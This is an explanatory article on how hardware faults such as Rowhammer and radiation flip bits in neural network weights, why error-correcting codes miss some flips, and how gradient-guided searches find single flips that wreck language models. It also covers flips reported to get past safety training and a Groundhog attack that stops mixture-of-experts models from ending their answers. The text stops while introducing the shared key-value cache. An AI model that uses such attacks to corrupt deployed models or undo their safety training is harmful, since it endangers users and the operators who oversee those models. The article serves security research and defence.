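# Bit flips and hardware faults that change neural network weights in operation

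## How weights are stored and how hardware can change them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of stored numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs well. During inference, when the trained network is in use, a computer multiplies the weights with each new input to produce an answer. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, or about 1.1 trillion zeros and ones.

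Developers test a model as a file of weights and generally treat that file as fixed. A running model, though, consists of electrical charges in memory chips and signals in processors, and both can change without warning. In a bit flip, a stored 0 becomes a 1, or a 1 becomes a 0, without any instruction to write it. A processor can also calculate wrongly from intact weights. Security researchers study how much harm an attacker could do by causing such faults on purpose. Engineers who run large fleets of computers study how often the faults happen by accident and how often they go unnoticed. Both kinds of research bear on whether the model in public use is still the one developers tested.

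### From the file to the multiplication

The tested file is stored on a disk. To start a running copy of the model, a server reads the file into its main memory, then copies the weights to the memory of one or more GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Operators can check the file with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from all its bytes, which changes if even one bit does. The check only detects changes made before it runs. If a bit later flips in the server's main memory, before the weights reach the GPU, the error ends up in the running model even though the file on disk is unchanged.

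A weight in use spends almost all its time in GPU memory, often days or weeks. MLC's guide *GPU Execution Model* describes this memory as the persistent store for tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold the weights. To compute with the weights, the GPU copies a small tile of the array into a fast scratchpad on the processor chip (up to 228 kilobytes per processing unit on NVIDIA's B200), multiplies the tile with the input, adds up the products and replaces the tile with the next one.

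How long a fault lasts depends on where it occurs. During inference the GPU only reads the weights, so normal operation doesn't replace a wrong bit in GPU memory. A flip in an on-chip copy disappears when the next tile overwrites it. A defective arithmetic unit can multiply two correct numbers and get a wrong product without changing any weight.

On-chip memory is a different type from main memory and has its own faults. In a technical note on memory errors, NVIDIA (2023) attributes a low level of unrepairable errors in parts of this memory to background radiation and tells customers to expect them even from healthy hardware.

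### Why memory cells lose their values

The main memory of computers and GPUs is DRAM. Ordinary processors use a type called DDR. According to *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), GPUs use either GDDR, found in workstation models such as NVIDIA's A6000, or HBM, which stacks layers of DRAM and appears only in data-centre models such as the A100 and H100. All three types have much the same arrays of memory cells.

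A DRAM cell stores one bit as the presence or absence of charge in a tiny capacitor, with a transistor as its gate. The cells form a grid, and a wire called the wordline runs along each row. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) describes how a chip accesses a row. The chip raises the voltage on the wordline, which opens all the gates in the row and lets the charges flow into a row buffer. This empties the cells, so the buffer immediately writes the charges back. Before opening another row in the same bank of memory, the chip lowers the wordline voltage to close the current one. Engineers call each opening of a row an activation.

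Charge also leaks away by itself, so the memory has to recharge, or refresh, each full cell before it reads as empty. The DDR3 standard, which was current when Kim and colleagues wrote, requires every row to be refreshed at least once every 64 milliseconds. GPU memory has a shorter cycle, which Lin, Qu and Saileshwar measured at about 22 milliseconds on the A6000. A refresh is electrically the same operation as opening the row. It restores whatever value the row buffer reads, and the chip keeps no other record of the original value. If a cell has leaked too much before it is refreshed, the refresh writes the wrong value back at full strength.

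Rowhammer makes memory cells lose their charge before this refresh deadline. Kim and colleagues found that repeatedly opening and closing a row, by raising and lowering its wordline, makes some cells in the neighbouring rows leak much faster, and a few of them run out of charge before their next refresh. Reading many times from a row that stayed open flipped no bits, so the errors depend on the number of openings rather than the number of reads. Refreshing more often removed the errors, as did opening the row less often. On the most sensitive of the three modules the team examined most closely, opening a row 139,000 times within one refresh period was enough to cause errors. That is about an eighth of the openings physically possible in that time.

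The researchers could not see inside the chips but offered three possible explanations for the leak. The changing voltage on one wordline may induce a voltage on the next and partly open its gates. Tiny unintended conducting bridges may connect neighbouring cells. Or energetic electrons may escape into the neighbouring row and make its cells leakier. At least one large manufacturer confirmed all three as potential causes. The effect appeared in 110 of 129 memory modules from three manufacturers, including every module made in 2012 and 2013, and the team reproduced it on ordinary Intel and AMD computers with a short program that needed no special privileges.

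That last result turned a reliability problem into a security problem. An operating system keeps programs apart by controlling which memory addresses each may use. A program that hammers a row uses only its own addresses, but the bit flips occur in an adjacent row, which may belong to another program.

An attacker can flip only certain bits, and each in only one direction. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016), in *RowHammer*, a summary of the same experiments, report that vulnerable cells fail only by losing charge. Charge stands for 1 in some cells and 0 in others, so a given cell can turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1, but not both. The failures are also repeatable, with more than 70% of the vulnerable cells flipping in every one of ten trials. An attacker who can test a chip beforehand can therefore learn which of its bits will flip, and in which direction.

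*Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) explains that newer chips are easier to disturb because manufacturers make cells smaller and place them closer together to fit more memory into the same area. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar collect the published thresholds, which are 139,000 activations for DDR3, about 10,000 for its successor DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power variety. Laboratory tests found a threshold of around 20,000 for HBM2, so HBM is vulnerable in principle. Attacks on working GPUs exist for GDDR memory, but according to *GPUBreach* (2026), nobody had demonstrated one on data-centre GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3 as of May 2026.

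Manufacturers have responded with circuits that detect frequently opened rows and refresh their neighbours early. *Revisiting RowHammer* noted in 2020 that researchers had already found ways around them. *PuDHammer* (2025) describes a related effect, RowPress, in which keeping a row open for a long time also flips bits in the rows beside it.

### What error-correcting codes repair, report and miss

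Memory hardware can guard against flips by storing a few extra bits with the data. The simplest scheme, parity, adds one bit that records whether a block contains an even or odd number of 1s. After a single flip, the block and its parity bit no longer match, so the hardware detects the error but cannot locate it, and it misses two flips because the block and parity bit match again.

An error-correcting code (ECC) uses more check bits and can also locate the error. The usual kind is SECDED (single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting). Server memory commonly has 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data. The memory controller computes the check bits when it writes a block and tests them when it reads the block back.

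SECDED works because only a small fraction of the possible patterns of data and check bits are valid, and any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits. If one bit of a valid block flips, the block differs from the original by one bit and from every other valid pattern by at least three, so the hardware can safely restore the nearest valid pattern. After two flips, the block may be as close to another valid pattern as it is to the original, so the hardware can detect the error but not correct it. After three flips, the block may be only one bit away from a different valid pattern. The hardware then flips that bit as if it were correcting a single-bit error, and delivers a block with four wrong bits and no warning.

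| Flips in one block | What SECDED does | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|
| One | Repairs the bit and counts a corrected error | The right value |
| Two | Reports an error that it cannot repair | Usually a forced stop |
| Three | Can "repair" a fourth, healthy bit | Possibly a wrong value, with no error signal |

The middle row shows a detected uncorrectable error. The bottom row shows one cause of silent data corruption, a wrong value that the hardware produces without any error signal.

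Kim and colleagues hammered every row of one of their worst modules and counted the vulnerable bits in each 64-bit word. About 9.7 million words had one, 181,856 had two, and 2,266 had three or four. SECDED would have repaired 98% of the damaged words, but roughly one in 4,400 had more flips than it can detect. These figures come from deliberate abuse of an unusually weak module, so they don't measure error rates in normal use. They do show that an attacker who can cause enough flips will eventually get three in the same word.

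Accidental errors can also get past SECDED. It works well when bits flip one at a time and independently, but a single particle of radiation can upset several neighbouring cells at once. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* used neutron beams to study such errors and reported that those affecting several bits were becoming relatively more common. Its proposed replacement codes cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED.

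On workstation GPUs, ECC reduces speed somewhat and takes up some memory, and users may switch it off. When it is on, these GPUs appear to store 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data (sixteen 16-bit weights), according to earlier analysis that *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) relies on. The same paper demonstrates Rowhammer attacks that succeed with ECC enabled. In response, NVIDIA advises users to keep ECC on but not to treat it as complete protection, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for scientists.

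A detected error is disruptive, but it is better for a model's weights than a silent one because the operator has to reload the model, which restores the correct weights. After a silent error, the operator has no reason to reload. When an error is detected on a data-centre GPU, NVIDIA's software ends the affected program and takes the damaged piece of memory out of use, while other programs on the same GPU usually keep running. NVIDIA describes the same recovery scheme for its newer Blackwell chips. On the workstation GPUs that Lin, Qu and colleagues studied, a detected error aborts everything running on the GPU, which then needs a reset.

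ECC also cannot catch errors made during computation, however strong the code, because it protects only stored numbers. If an arithmetic unit returns a wrong product and the GPU writes it to memory, the memory computes valid check bits for the wrong number.

### Chosen faults and random faults

A chosen fault is a bit flip that an attacker selects for its effect on the model. A random fault is a bit flip or wrong calculation that nobody selected, usually caused by defects, wear or radiation. A memory cell that loses its charge ends up in the same state whether a neutron or an attacker's program caused the loss, and ECC handles both cases the same way.

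The danger from random faults depends on how often they occur and how much harm they do on average, across all the places they might land. An attacker chooses which bits to flip, so the danger from an attack depends on the most harmful bit the attacker can reach. Some bits of a weight barely alter its value and others change it enormously, so a model may tolerate thousands of flips in random positions and still break after one in a bad position. Experiments with random faults therefore can't establish that a model is safe against an attacker, and operators can't use a laboratory attack to estimate how often ordinary machines go wrong.

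An attacker using Rowhammer must usually run a program on the same hardware as the victim, such as a cloud GPU shared by several customers, and must get the victim's weights stored in memory cells that can flip.

### Lasting faults and passing faults

A weight that changes in GPU memory stays changed until somebody reloads the model. In the meantime, every calculation that uses the weight uses the wrong value, for every user of that copy of the model, though the effect may be too small to matter.

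A single wrong calculation during inference is a temporary fault that spoils one result. A language model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, based on what it has written so far, so an early error can make the rest of the answer wrong too. The error does not carry over to the next conversation. A processor with a permanent defect falls between a temporary fault and a corrupted weight, because it can repeat the same wrong calculation whenever the same conditions recur, even though all the weights in memory are correct.

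During training, a temporary hardware fault can have a lasting effect on the weights. At each step, the computer calculates a gradient *g* for every weight, which indicates how the weight should change to reduce the model's errors. In the simplest version, it then replaces the weight *w* with *w* − *ηg*, where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a faulty processor miscalculates *g*, the new weight is also wrong, and the next step starts from that wrong weight. Large training runs also combine gradients from many machines and use the result to update the weights on all of them, so one faulty processor can alter the weights on every machine. Later training may correct the error or compound it.

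When such a training run ends, the developer saves the weights to a file, including the error. A hash of the file will not reveal the error because it is computed from the faulty weights. Tests of the finished model also use those weights, so the results reflect any effect the error has on the tested behavior, but not the effect of a bit flip that occurs later in GPU memory.

### One tested copy and many running copies

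A popular model runs as many replicas, each stored in the memory of its own group of GPUs. A thousand replicas of the 70-billion-weight model would occupy about 10<sup>15</sup> bits of memory. Testers normally examine one copy, or a few, before release. To apply their results to the rest, an operator has to assume that every replica loaded the same file, that its memory still holds what it loaded, and that its processors calculate correctly. The operator can check the first assumption with a hash, but the other two depend on the hardware and have to stay true for as long as the replica runs.

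Comparing replicas is of limited help in detecting faults, because healthy copies can give slightly different answers to the same question. Computers round off as they add, and the order of the additions varies, so a small discrepancy doesn't prove there is a fault. In practice, most safety testers assume that test results from one copy hold for every running copy.

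## What one flipped bit does to a weight, by calculation

How much a bit flip changes a weight depends mostly on which bit flips. Anyone can calculate the change without testing hardware or running a model, because the number formats are public standards.

### Number formats

Most models store their weights as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. One sign bit makes the number positive or negative. Some of the other bits hold the exponent, a power of two that sets the number's rough size, and the rest hold the mantissa, which supplies its digits. With sign bit *s*, exponent field *e* and mantissa *m*, the value is

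(−1)<sup>*s*</sup> × 2<sup>*e* − bias</sup> × 1.*m*

The bias is a constant that makes room for negative powers, and 1.*m* is a binary number from 1 up to almost 2.

FP32, the old 32-bit default, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. FP16 halves the storage by using 5 exponent bits (with a bias of 15) and 10 mantissa bits, so it is fairly precise but cannot go above 65,504. BF16 is also 16 bits long but has the same 8 exponent bits and bias of 127 as FP32, which leaves only 7 bits for the mantissa. Its maximum is about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Developers like this range because training produces very small and very large numbers, but it also means that a flipped bit can make a weight much larger than it could in FP16.

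Eight-bit integers (INT8) have no exponent. Developers often shrink a finished model by quantizing it, which means rounding each weight to a whole number and storing one scale per group of weights. The weight in use is the whole number times the scale. In the usual encoding, the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32 and so on down to 1, so the range is −128 to 127.

### Flipping the bits of 0.05

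A weight of 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2<sup>−5</sup>. FP16 adds 15 to the exponent, so it stores −5 as 10, or 01010 in binary. Flipping the top bit of this field gives 11010, or 26, which changes the power of two from 2<sup>−5</sup> to 2<sup>11</sup>. This multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, to about 3,277. The exact result is 3,276 because FP16 rounds 0.05 down slightly.

In BF16 the exponent field holds 122 (01111010), and its top bit is worth 128. Flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 2<sup>128</sup>, to about 1.7 × 10<sup>37</sup>. An INT8 model with a scale of 0.001 would store the weight as 50. Flipping the top bit there gives −78, a change of 128 steps, which is the largest change a single flip can make to an INT8 weight.

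| Bit that flips | FP16 | BF16 | INT8 (scale 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04999 | 0.05005 | 0.050 |
| Last bit | 0.05002 | 0.04980 | 0.051 |
| Sign or top bit | −0.04999 | −0.05005 | −0.078 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.000195 | 2.7 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | no exponent |
| Top exponent bit | 3,276 | 1.7 × 10<sup>37</sup> | no exponent |

Flipping the last mantissa bit changes a weight by 0.06% in FP16 and 0.5% in BF16, about as much as ordinary rounding. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) shows from the formula above that flipping even the top mantissa bit changes a weight by at most half its size.

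Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Terminal Brain Damage* why flipping the second exponent bit makes a weight smaller. In FP32, and so in BF16, any weight between about 0.00003 and 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit and a 1 in each of the next three. Flipping one of those three lowers the exponent, which moves the weight towards zero.

Weights between 1 and 2 are a special case because their exponent field is a 0 followed by all 1s. Flipping the top exponent bit makes the whole field 1s, a pattern the formats reserve for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an undefined result. A weight of exactly 1 becomes infinity, and any other weight in the range becomes NaN. The fault is easy to notice because any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, and the model usually stops producing sensible output. Published examples sometimes get this case wrong. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*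 (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives about 3.1 × 10<sup>38</sup> for a top-exponent flip in an FP32 value of 1.5, but the correct result is NaN.

Few weights are that large, though. Most lie between −1 and 1, as Hong and colleagues note. In *LCT*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that 9 to 11 of the 256 possible exponents covered at least 99% of the weights in the largest groups in the model Nemotron-H-8B. So nearly every weight in such a model has a top exponent bit of 0, and flipping that bit would turn nearly every one into an enormous finite number. A weight of zero would become 2.

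### Quantized models and their scales

An INT8 weight can't grow this much because the quantization scale caps the size of any faulty value, as *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) points out. That paper used electromagnetic pulses to corrupt models on embedded hardware.

The scale has no such cap. It is often a floating-point number, and every weight in the group depends on it. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes two 4-bit formats that current hardware supports. In MXFP4, each weight has one of eight magnitudes between 0 and 6, and a block of 32 weights shares a scale consisting only of exponent bits. Flipping the top bit of that scale from 0 to 1 multiplies all 32 weights by 2<sup>128</sup>. NVFP4 has blocks of 16 and a scale with only 4 exponent bits, so the same flip normally multiplies the block by 256. But NVFP4 also keeps one FP32 scale for the whole weight array, and a flip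 in its top exponent bit can multiply every weight in the array by 2<sup>128</sup>.

A flip in a stored integer changes only one weight, but a flip in a shared scale can change many. In one part of the language model Llama-3-8B, *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) counted 1 changed weight per flipped bit before quantization and 70 after AWQ, a common 4-bit method. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) also found that random flips did more damage in the high-precision parts of quantized models than in the quantized weights. Claims that quantized models resist bit flips are about the integers and may not cover the scales.

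### From the weight to the output

If one weight changes by Δ*w* and its input is *x*, the sum of products that the network computes changes by Δ*w* × *x*.

When *x* is zero, the flip has no effect. Zeros are common in some models. Zhu and colleagues found that 93% of one group of intermediate values in Nemotron-H-8B were exactly zero. A corrupted weight that multiplies such values could be harmless for most words but cause severe errors on a few.

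When *x* isn't zero, the effect depends on the later layers. Many image networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a large negative sum becomes zero. Hong and colleagues found that about half the weights in a small digit-recognition network were vulnerable, meaning that flipping a single bit in the weight could cut accuracy by more than a tenth. With a function that lets negative numbers through, the share rose to 99%.

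Transformers, the networks behind language models, do less to contain a large error. Ko and colleagues point out that attention mixes the faulty value into the calculations for other words and that residual connections copy it forward from layer to layer. Normalization, which rescales a list of values to a standard size, doesn't remove the error. Suppose a list has 4,096 values, all about 1 in size, and the flipped FP16 weight, with an input of 0.5, raises one of them to 1,638. Dividing the list by its root mean square reduces the bad value to 64 and shrinks the other 4,095 to about 0.04, so the next layer receives little besides the error. With the BF16 version of the flip, the square of the bad value is too large even for FP32, and the outcome depends on how the software treats infinity.

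### An approximation for small changes

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the data. For a small change in one weight, the change in loss is roughly

Δ*L* ≈ *g* Δ*w* + ½ *h* (Δ*w*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *g* is the gradient and *h* is the curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes with the weight. In a well-trained model the gradient is close to zero, so some methods keep only the curvature term. *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces that idea to work by LeCun and colleagues in 1989.

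With made-up but unremarkable values of *g* = 0.001 and *h* = 0.1, flipping the last mantissa bit of the BF16 weight changes the loss by about 0.0000002, which is too small to detect. For the top-exponent flip in FP16, the same formula gives a rise of more than 500,000. That is unrealistic, since a language model that guesses blindly among 128,000 word pieces has a loss of only about 11.8. The formula assumes that the loss follows the same parabola however far the weight moves, which isn't true of a real network with normalization and cut-offs.

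The approximation fails long before changes get that big. Hu and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits, which changes each weight only slightly. The formula predicted that the loss would rise by about 0.0008, but it rose by 0.1, around 120 times as much. When they moved the weights only a thousandth of the way to their rounded values, the prediction was within about 7% of the actual change. They moved roughly a billion weights together, so this isn't a direct test of a single flip. But a top-exponent flip moves its weight many thousands of times further than rounding does, so the formula seems unlikely to do better there. The reliable way to measure the damage from changes that large is to run the altered model.

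### Why most random flips do little

A 16-bit weight has one top exponent bit, so a random flip has a 94% chance of hitting a different bit. For a weight of 0.05, in FP16 or BF16, flipping any of the other fifteen bits leaves a value between −0.05 and 0.8. Many of these flips just make the weight smaller. Losing a weight is usually harmless too. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers deleted 30–50% of a model's weights, smallest first, without retraining it.

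There are exceptions. The same team set a handful of so-called super weights to zero in five language models. In OLMo-1B, this multiplied perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by more than 3,600. A flip that shrinks one of these weights could therefore be very destructive. Size doesn't reliably identify these weights, since zeroing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect. A larger change to a weight also doesn't always do more harm. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) found that chosen sign flips in image networks usually did more harm than top-exponent flips.

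Integer weights have a milder version of the same imbalance. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculate the expected squared error in a sum of products when every bit of its *B*-bit integer weights flips independently with probability *p*. For small *p* it is close to

*p* × (4<sup>*B*</sup> − 1)/3 × (the sum of the squared inputs)

For 8-bit weights the middle factor is 21,845, and the top bit contributes 128<sup>2</sup> = 16,384 of it, or three quarters. In BF16 the top exponent bit contributes almost all of the expected error, so the average is a poor description of a typical flip.

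Experiments mostly support this. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found that language models running in FP16 tolerated most flips but not those in the top exponent bit, and *LM-Fix* (2025) found that flips in the lowest bits did not meaningfully change perplexity. But the risk grows as flips accumulate. After eleven random flips in 16-bit weights, the chance that at least one has hit a top exponent bit is slightly over 50%.

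### The belief in graceful degradation

Researchers long expected neural networks to cope well with damage. This is called graceful degradation, which *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) defines as performance that declines in a controlled way as faults get worse. It is a weaker property than fault tolerance, which guarantees that the system keeps working properly. *A Study of Deep Learning Robustness Against Computation Failures* (2017) gives the usual reasoning that networks learn to reject noise in their inputs, so they might also reject the "noise" of faulty calculations. Hong and colleagues cite supporting evidence from an experiment in which an image classifier lost no more than 5% accuracy after random errors in 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights.

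Hong and colleagues then flipped bits one at a time in 19 image networks. Every network had at least one weight where a single flip cut the network's accuracy by more than 90%. In the five networks where they compared the two directions of flip, every damaging flip went from 0 to 1.

The two findings are compatible because networks tolerate noise when the errors are small and numerous enough to partly cancel, whereas a number like 10<sup>37</sup> outweighs everything else in the sum. So the old belief still holds for rounding, for mantissa flips and for the loss of most individual weights. It also holds better for integers than for floating-point numbers. In one of Hong and colleagues' digit-recognition networks, using low-precision weights cut the share of vulnerable weights from about 50% to 1–2%. But the belief only ever concerned typical damage, so it doesn't extend to deliberately chosen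 faults.

### Which bits flip, and how behaviour changes

All these calculations assume that a flip has already happened. They don't estimate how likely real hardware is to produce that flip, and treating every bit as equally likely to fail can give the wrong answer. Rowhammer can flip a given cell in only one direction, so a top exponent bit that holds a 0 is at risk only if its cell fails towards 1. Bacellar and colleagues warn that real faults also come in clusters, for example when a whole wordline fails, and that their formulas don't cover this. Error correction may also repair the flip before the processor uses the weight.

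Calculation is even less useful for predicting how the model's behaviour changes. The loss is an average over many examples, so a flip that raises it by 0.001 may have made every answer very slightly worse, or it may have reversed the answers to one rare kind of question and left nearly all the others unchanged. The formula gives the same number in both cases. Testers have to give the model dangerous requests to find out whether it still refuses them after a bit flip.

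## Simulated attacks that search for the most damaging bits

Researchers usually study how a bit flip affects a model's behaviour by making the flip in software. They load the model, change one bit of one weight, run a test and put the bit back. This method is exact and fast enough to try thousands of flips, but it doesn't show that an attacker could flip the same bit in somebody else's machine.

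### Trying every bit in image networks

Hong and colleagues tried flipping every bit of every weight only in the eight smallest of their 19 image networks, which recognize handwritten digits. They estimated that doing the same for VGG16, a photo classifier with 138 million weights, would take 942 days. For VGG16 and four other networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, they therefore flipped only the top exponent bit, in random samples of 20,000 weights. They counted a weight as vulnerable if one flip reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth, and between 41% and 49% of the sampled weights were. That is probably a slight underestimate, since they ignored the other 31 bits of each weight. Doubling the width of a network left the share at about half, so wider networks had more vulnerable weights. Dropout and batch normalization, two common training techniques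 that tend to keep weights small, lowered the share by at most six percentage points.

An attacker hardly needs to search a network like VGG16 for damaging bits. Flipping the top exponent bit of a randomly chosen VGG16 weight does serious damage 42% of the time. Flipping a completely random bit does so an estimated 1.3% of the time at least.

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) found a similar weakness in ResNet-18, another photo classifier. Flipping the top exponent bit of one random floating-point weight was enough to stop it working. They considered floating-point models too easy a target and turned to INT8 networks, where no single flip can make a weight enormous.

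### Why gradients find what chance misses

Rakin and colleagues used a search to choose which bits to flip in the INT8 version of ResNet-18. Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits reduced its ImageNet accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. Flipping 100 random bits reduced accuracy by only 0.6%. The search-based attack needed 17 flips on AlexNet, an older network, and 11 each on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

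The difference comes from how small errors add up. When several weights change slightly, the change in loss is roughly

Δ*L* ≈ *g*<sub>1</sub>Δ*w*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub>Δ*w*<sub>2</sub> + *g*<sub>3</sub>Δ*w*<sub>3</sub> + …

where each *g* is the gradient for one weight. With random flips, most of these terms are tiny, because most gradients are close to zero and most bits are worth little. The terms are also negative about as often as positive, so they partly cancel, and four times as many flips produce only about twice the typical total. An attacker who knows the gradients can pick terms that are all large and all positive. Their total grows in step with the number of flips.

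Gradients are also quick to compute. Training software calculates them for every weight in one backward pass, so the search doesn't have to test 93 million bits individually.

The formula is inaccurate for large changes, as the previous section explained, but the search uses the gradients only to shortlist bits. It then measures the actual loss after the most promising flips, so a crude estimate is good enough if it ranks some very harmful bits near the top.

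The damage also depends on which layer the flips are in. In a version of VGG16 that sorts small pictures into ten categories, 20 chosen flips in the first layer cut accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85%. Rakin and colleagues think that later layers multiply early errors, although in ResNets the damaging bits were spread more evenly across layers.

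The 13 bits aren't the network's only weak spot. The search used a few hundred sample images, and the number of flips needed varied with the sample. In the smallest network the team tested, five runs with 8-bit weights needed between 7 and 17 flips. Training a network to withstand chosen flips didn't help, which the team attributed to the large number of other bits available. The attacker needs to know every weight, but not the training data.

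### A single flip in a language model

Language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights as these image networks, so it seemed plausible that they would have enough redundancy to tolerate bit flips. The early results conflicted. One group flipped 500 sign bits in the language model Qwen-1.8B and saw no meaningful loss of accuracy. *BitFlipScope* (2025) reports that another attack, GenBFA, reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama 3 8B from 67.3% to 0% with three flips.

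*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) found a single bit flip in Qwen-1.8B that reduced its accuracy on the same test to zero. The model had appeared robust only because the earlier attack was limited to sign bits.

They then tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on two benchmarks. MMLU is an exam with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%, and SST-2 asks whether a sentence is positive or negative. The search considered only flips that left the weight within the normal range for its layer. This excludes the enormous values that crash a program, and a check for out-of-range weights would not detect the remaining flips. Even with this restriction, every BF16 model had single flips that reduced both scores to zero.

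| Model | MMLU accuracy before (BF16) | Single bits that push it below 25% (BF16) | The same, INT8 weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 38 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 52 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 22 | none (5 flips needed) |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 40 | 2 |

The counts are a lower limit because the team tested only the 100 most promising flips at each step. They are also inconsistent, since the paper reports 4 such bits in one place and 39 in another for what appears to be the same test of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights.

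Random flips do far less damage than flips chosen by a search. *Not All Errors Are Equal* reports that the model Phi averaged 64.0 over 13 benchmarks after one random bit flip in a weight, and 61.9 after two in the same weight.

Flipping the bits that Guo and colleagues found with MMLU also ruined performance on other tasks. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 62% to zero. Many of Llama's critical bits were in one block of weights near the start of the model, but when the team excluded that block from the search, they found 18 more critical bits elsewhere. Protecting only the weakest part of a model would therefore not be enough. On one GPU, the search took 12 minutes for the smallest Qwen3 model and 18 minutes for the largest. It requires full access to the weights, which an attacker has for any openly published model but not normally for a closed one.

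Guo and colleagues call their attack sneaky, but the word describes the weight's value rather than the model's behaviour. Guessing would get a quarter of the MMLU questions right, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Users would probably notice this quickly.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, offer an explanation of why so few bits matter so much. In each of 500 trials, they took OPT-125M, a small language model with INT8 weights, and flipped about three in every 10,000 of those weights' bits at random, or roughly 200,000 bits. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but the model collapsed in 26. They then replayed individual flips from some of those 26 trials and found single flips that caused the collapse by themselves. In the cases they traced, the corrupted weights all multiplied the same input value, which reached about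 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The error in the output is the change in the weight times its input, so a flip there caused an error about 30 times as large as the same flip would have caused with an input of 0.2.

### Claims about which failure a flip produces

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, claim that the choice of bit determines how a model fails. They studied Qwen and DeepSeek models in GGUF, a file format that people often use to run quantized models on their own computers. They chose five bits to produce factual errors, five to weaken reasoning and five to make the model generate harmful content, and compared these with 15 random bits. They assume that the attacker knows the weight file and can run programs on the victim's machine.

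With the bits chosen for harmful content, 91% of the samples got past the model's safety training. Average accuracy was 5%, compared with 57% for the random bits. If a single flip really can bypass safety training, it matters more for safety than a flip that makes the model output nonsense, because the model would still be answering.

But the evidence is weak. The paper describes each group as undergoing "500-bit flip units", which is hard to reconcile with a claim about single flips. A panel of AI agents judged the damaged models' answers. An accuracy of 5% also looks more like general collapse than like a working model that has lost its safety training. The text gives a figure for the output layer that the paper's table lists for a different part of the model. The result needs to be replicated independently, with one clearly identified flip at a time. Researchers have also carried out more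 controlled attacks, using flips to plant backdoors or change the answer to one particular input.

### Mixture-of-experts models that can't stop

In the Groundhog attack, Lin and colleagues tried to make models more expensive to use rather than make them give wrong answers. Many providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, so longer outputs cost users more.

The attack targeted mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers consist of many smaller networks called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and selects only the top few. The team found experts that were active mainly when the model was about to produce the token that ends an answer. If the router stops selecting those experts, the model has trouble ending its answers.

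The attack changed three bits in the router for each targeted expert. The attacker must know all the weights, which the team considers realistic because the models are public. The table shows the results for sorting news articles by topic, with answers capped at 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Experts targeted | Increase in answer length | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37 | 2,510% | 84%, 80% |
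| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 131% | 86%, 75% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 40 | 46,400% | 81%, 16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 | 556% | 80%, 79% |

More flips didn't always work better. Targeting just two experts in Phi-3.5-MoE, with six flips in total, lengthened the answers by 526%.

The percentages look more dramatic than they are, because the normal answer to such a question can be a single word. Three of the four models could still do the task, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite broke down and produced gibberish on some tests. Quality fell more on longer tasks. When GPT-OSS-20B summarized conversations, its score for overlap with a human summary fell from 0.20 to 0.07. Low perplexity, which the team cites as a sign that the text stayed coherent, is weak evidence of this. The team describes what the models write without these experts as repetitive loops, and repetition is easy to predict.

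Some of the paper's most striking results come from switching the experts off by hand rather than from flipping bits. These include the average increase of 5,912% in the abstract and a test with a coding agent, where the model reached its step limit on all ten tasks.

### Flips in the shared cache

Besides the weights, a server holds a key-value cache that also affects every answer. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token in this cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Many requests to a service begin with the same instructions from the operator, so the serving program vLLM keeps one copy of the results for that shared opening and reuses it across those requests.

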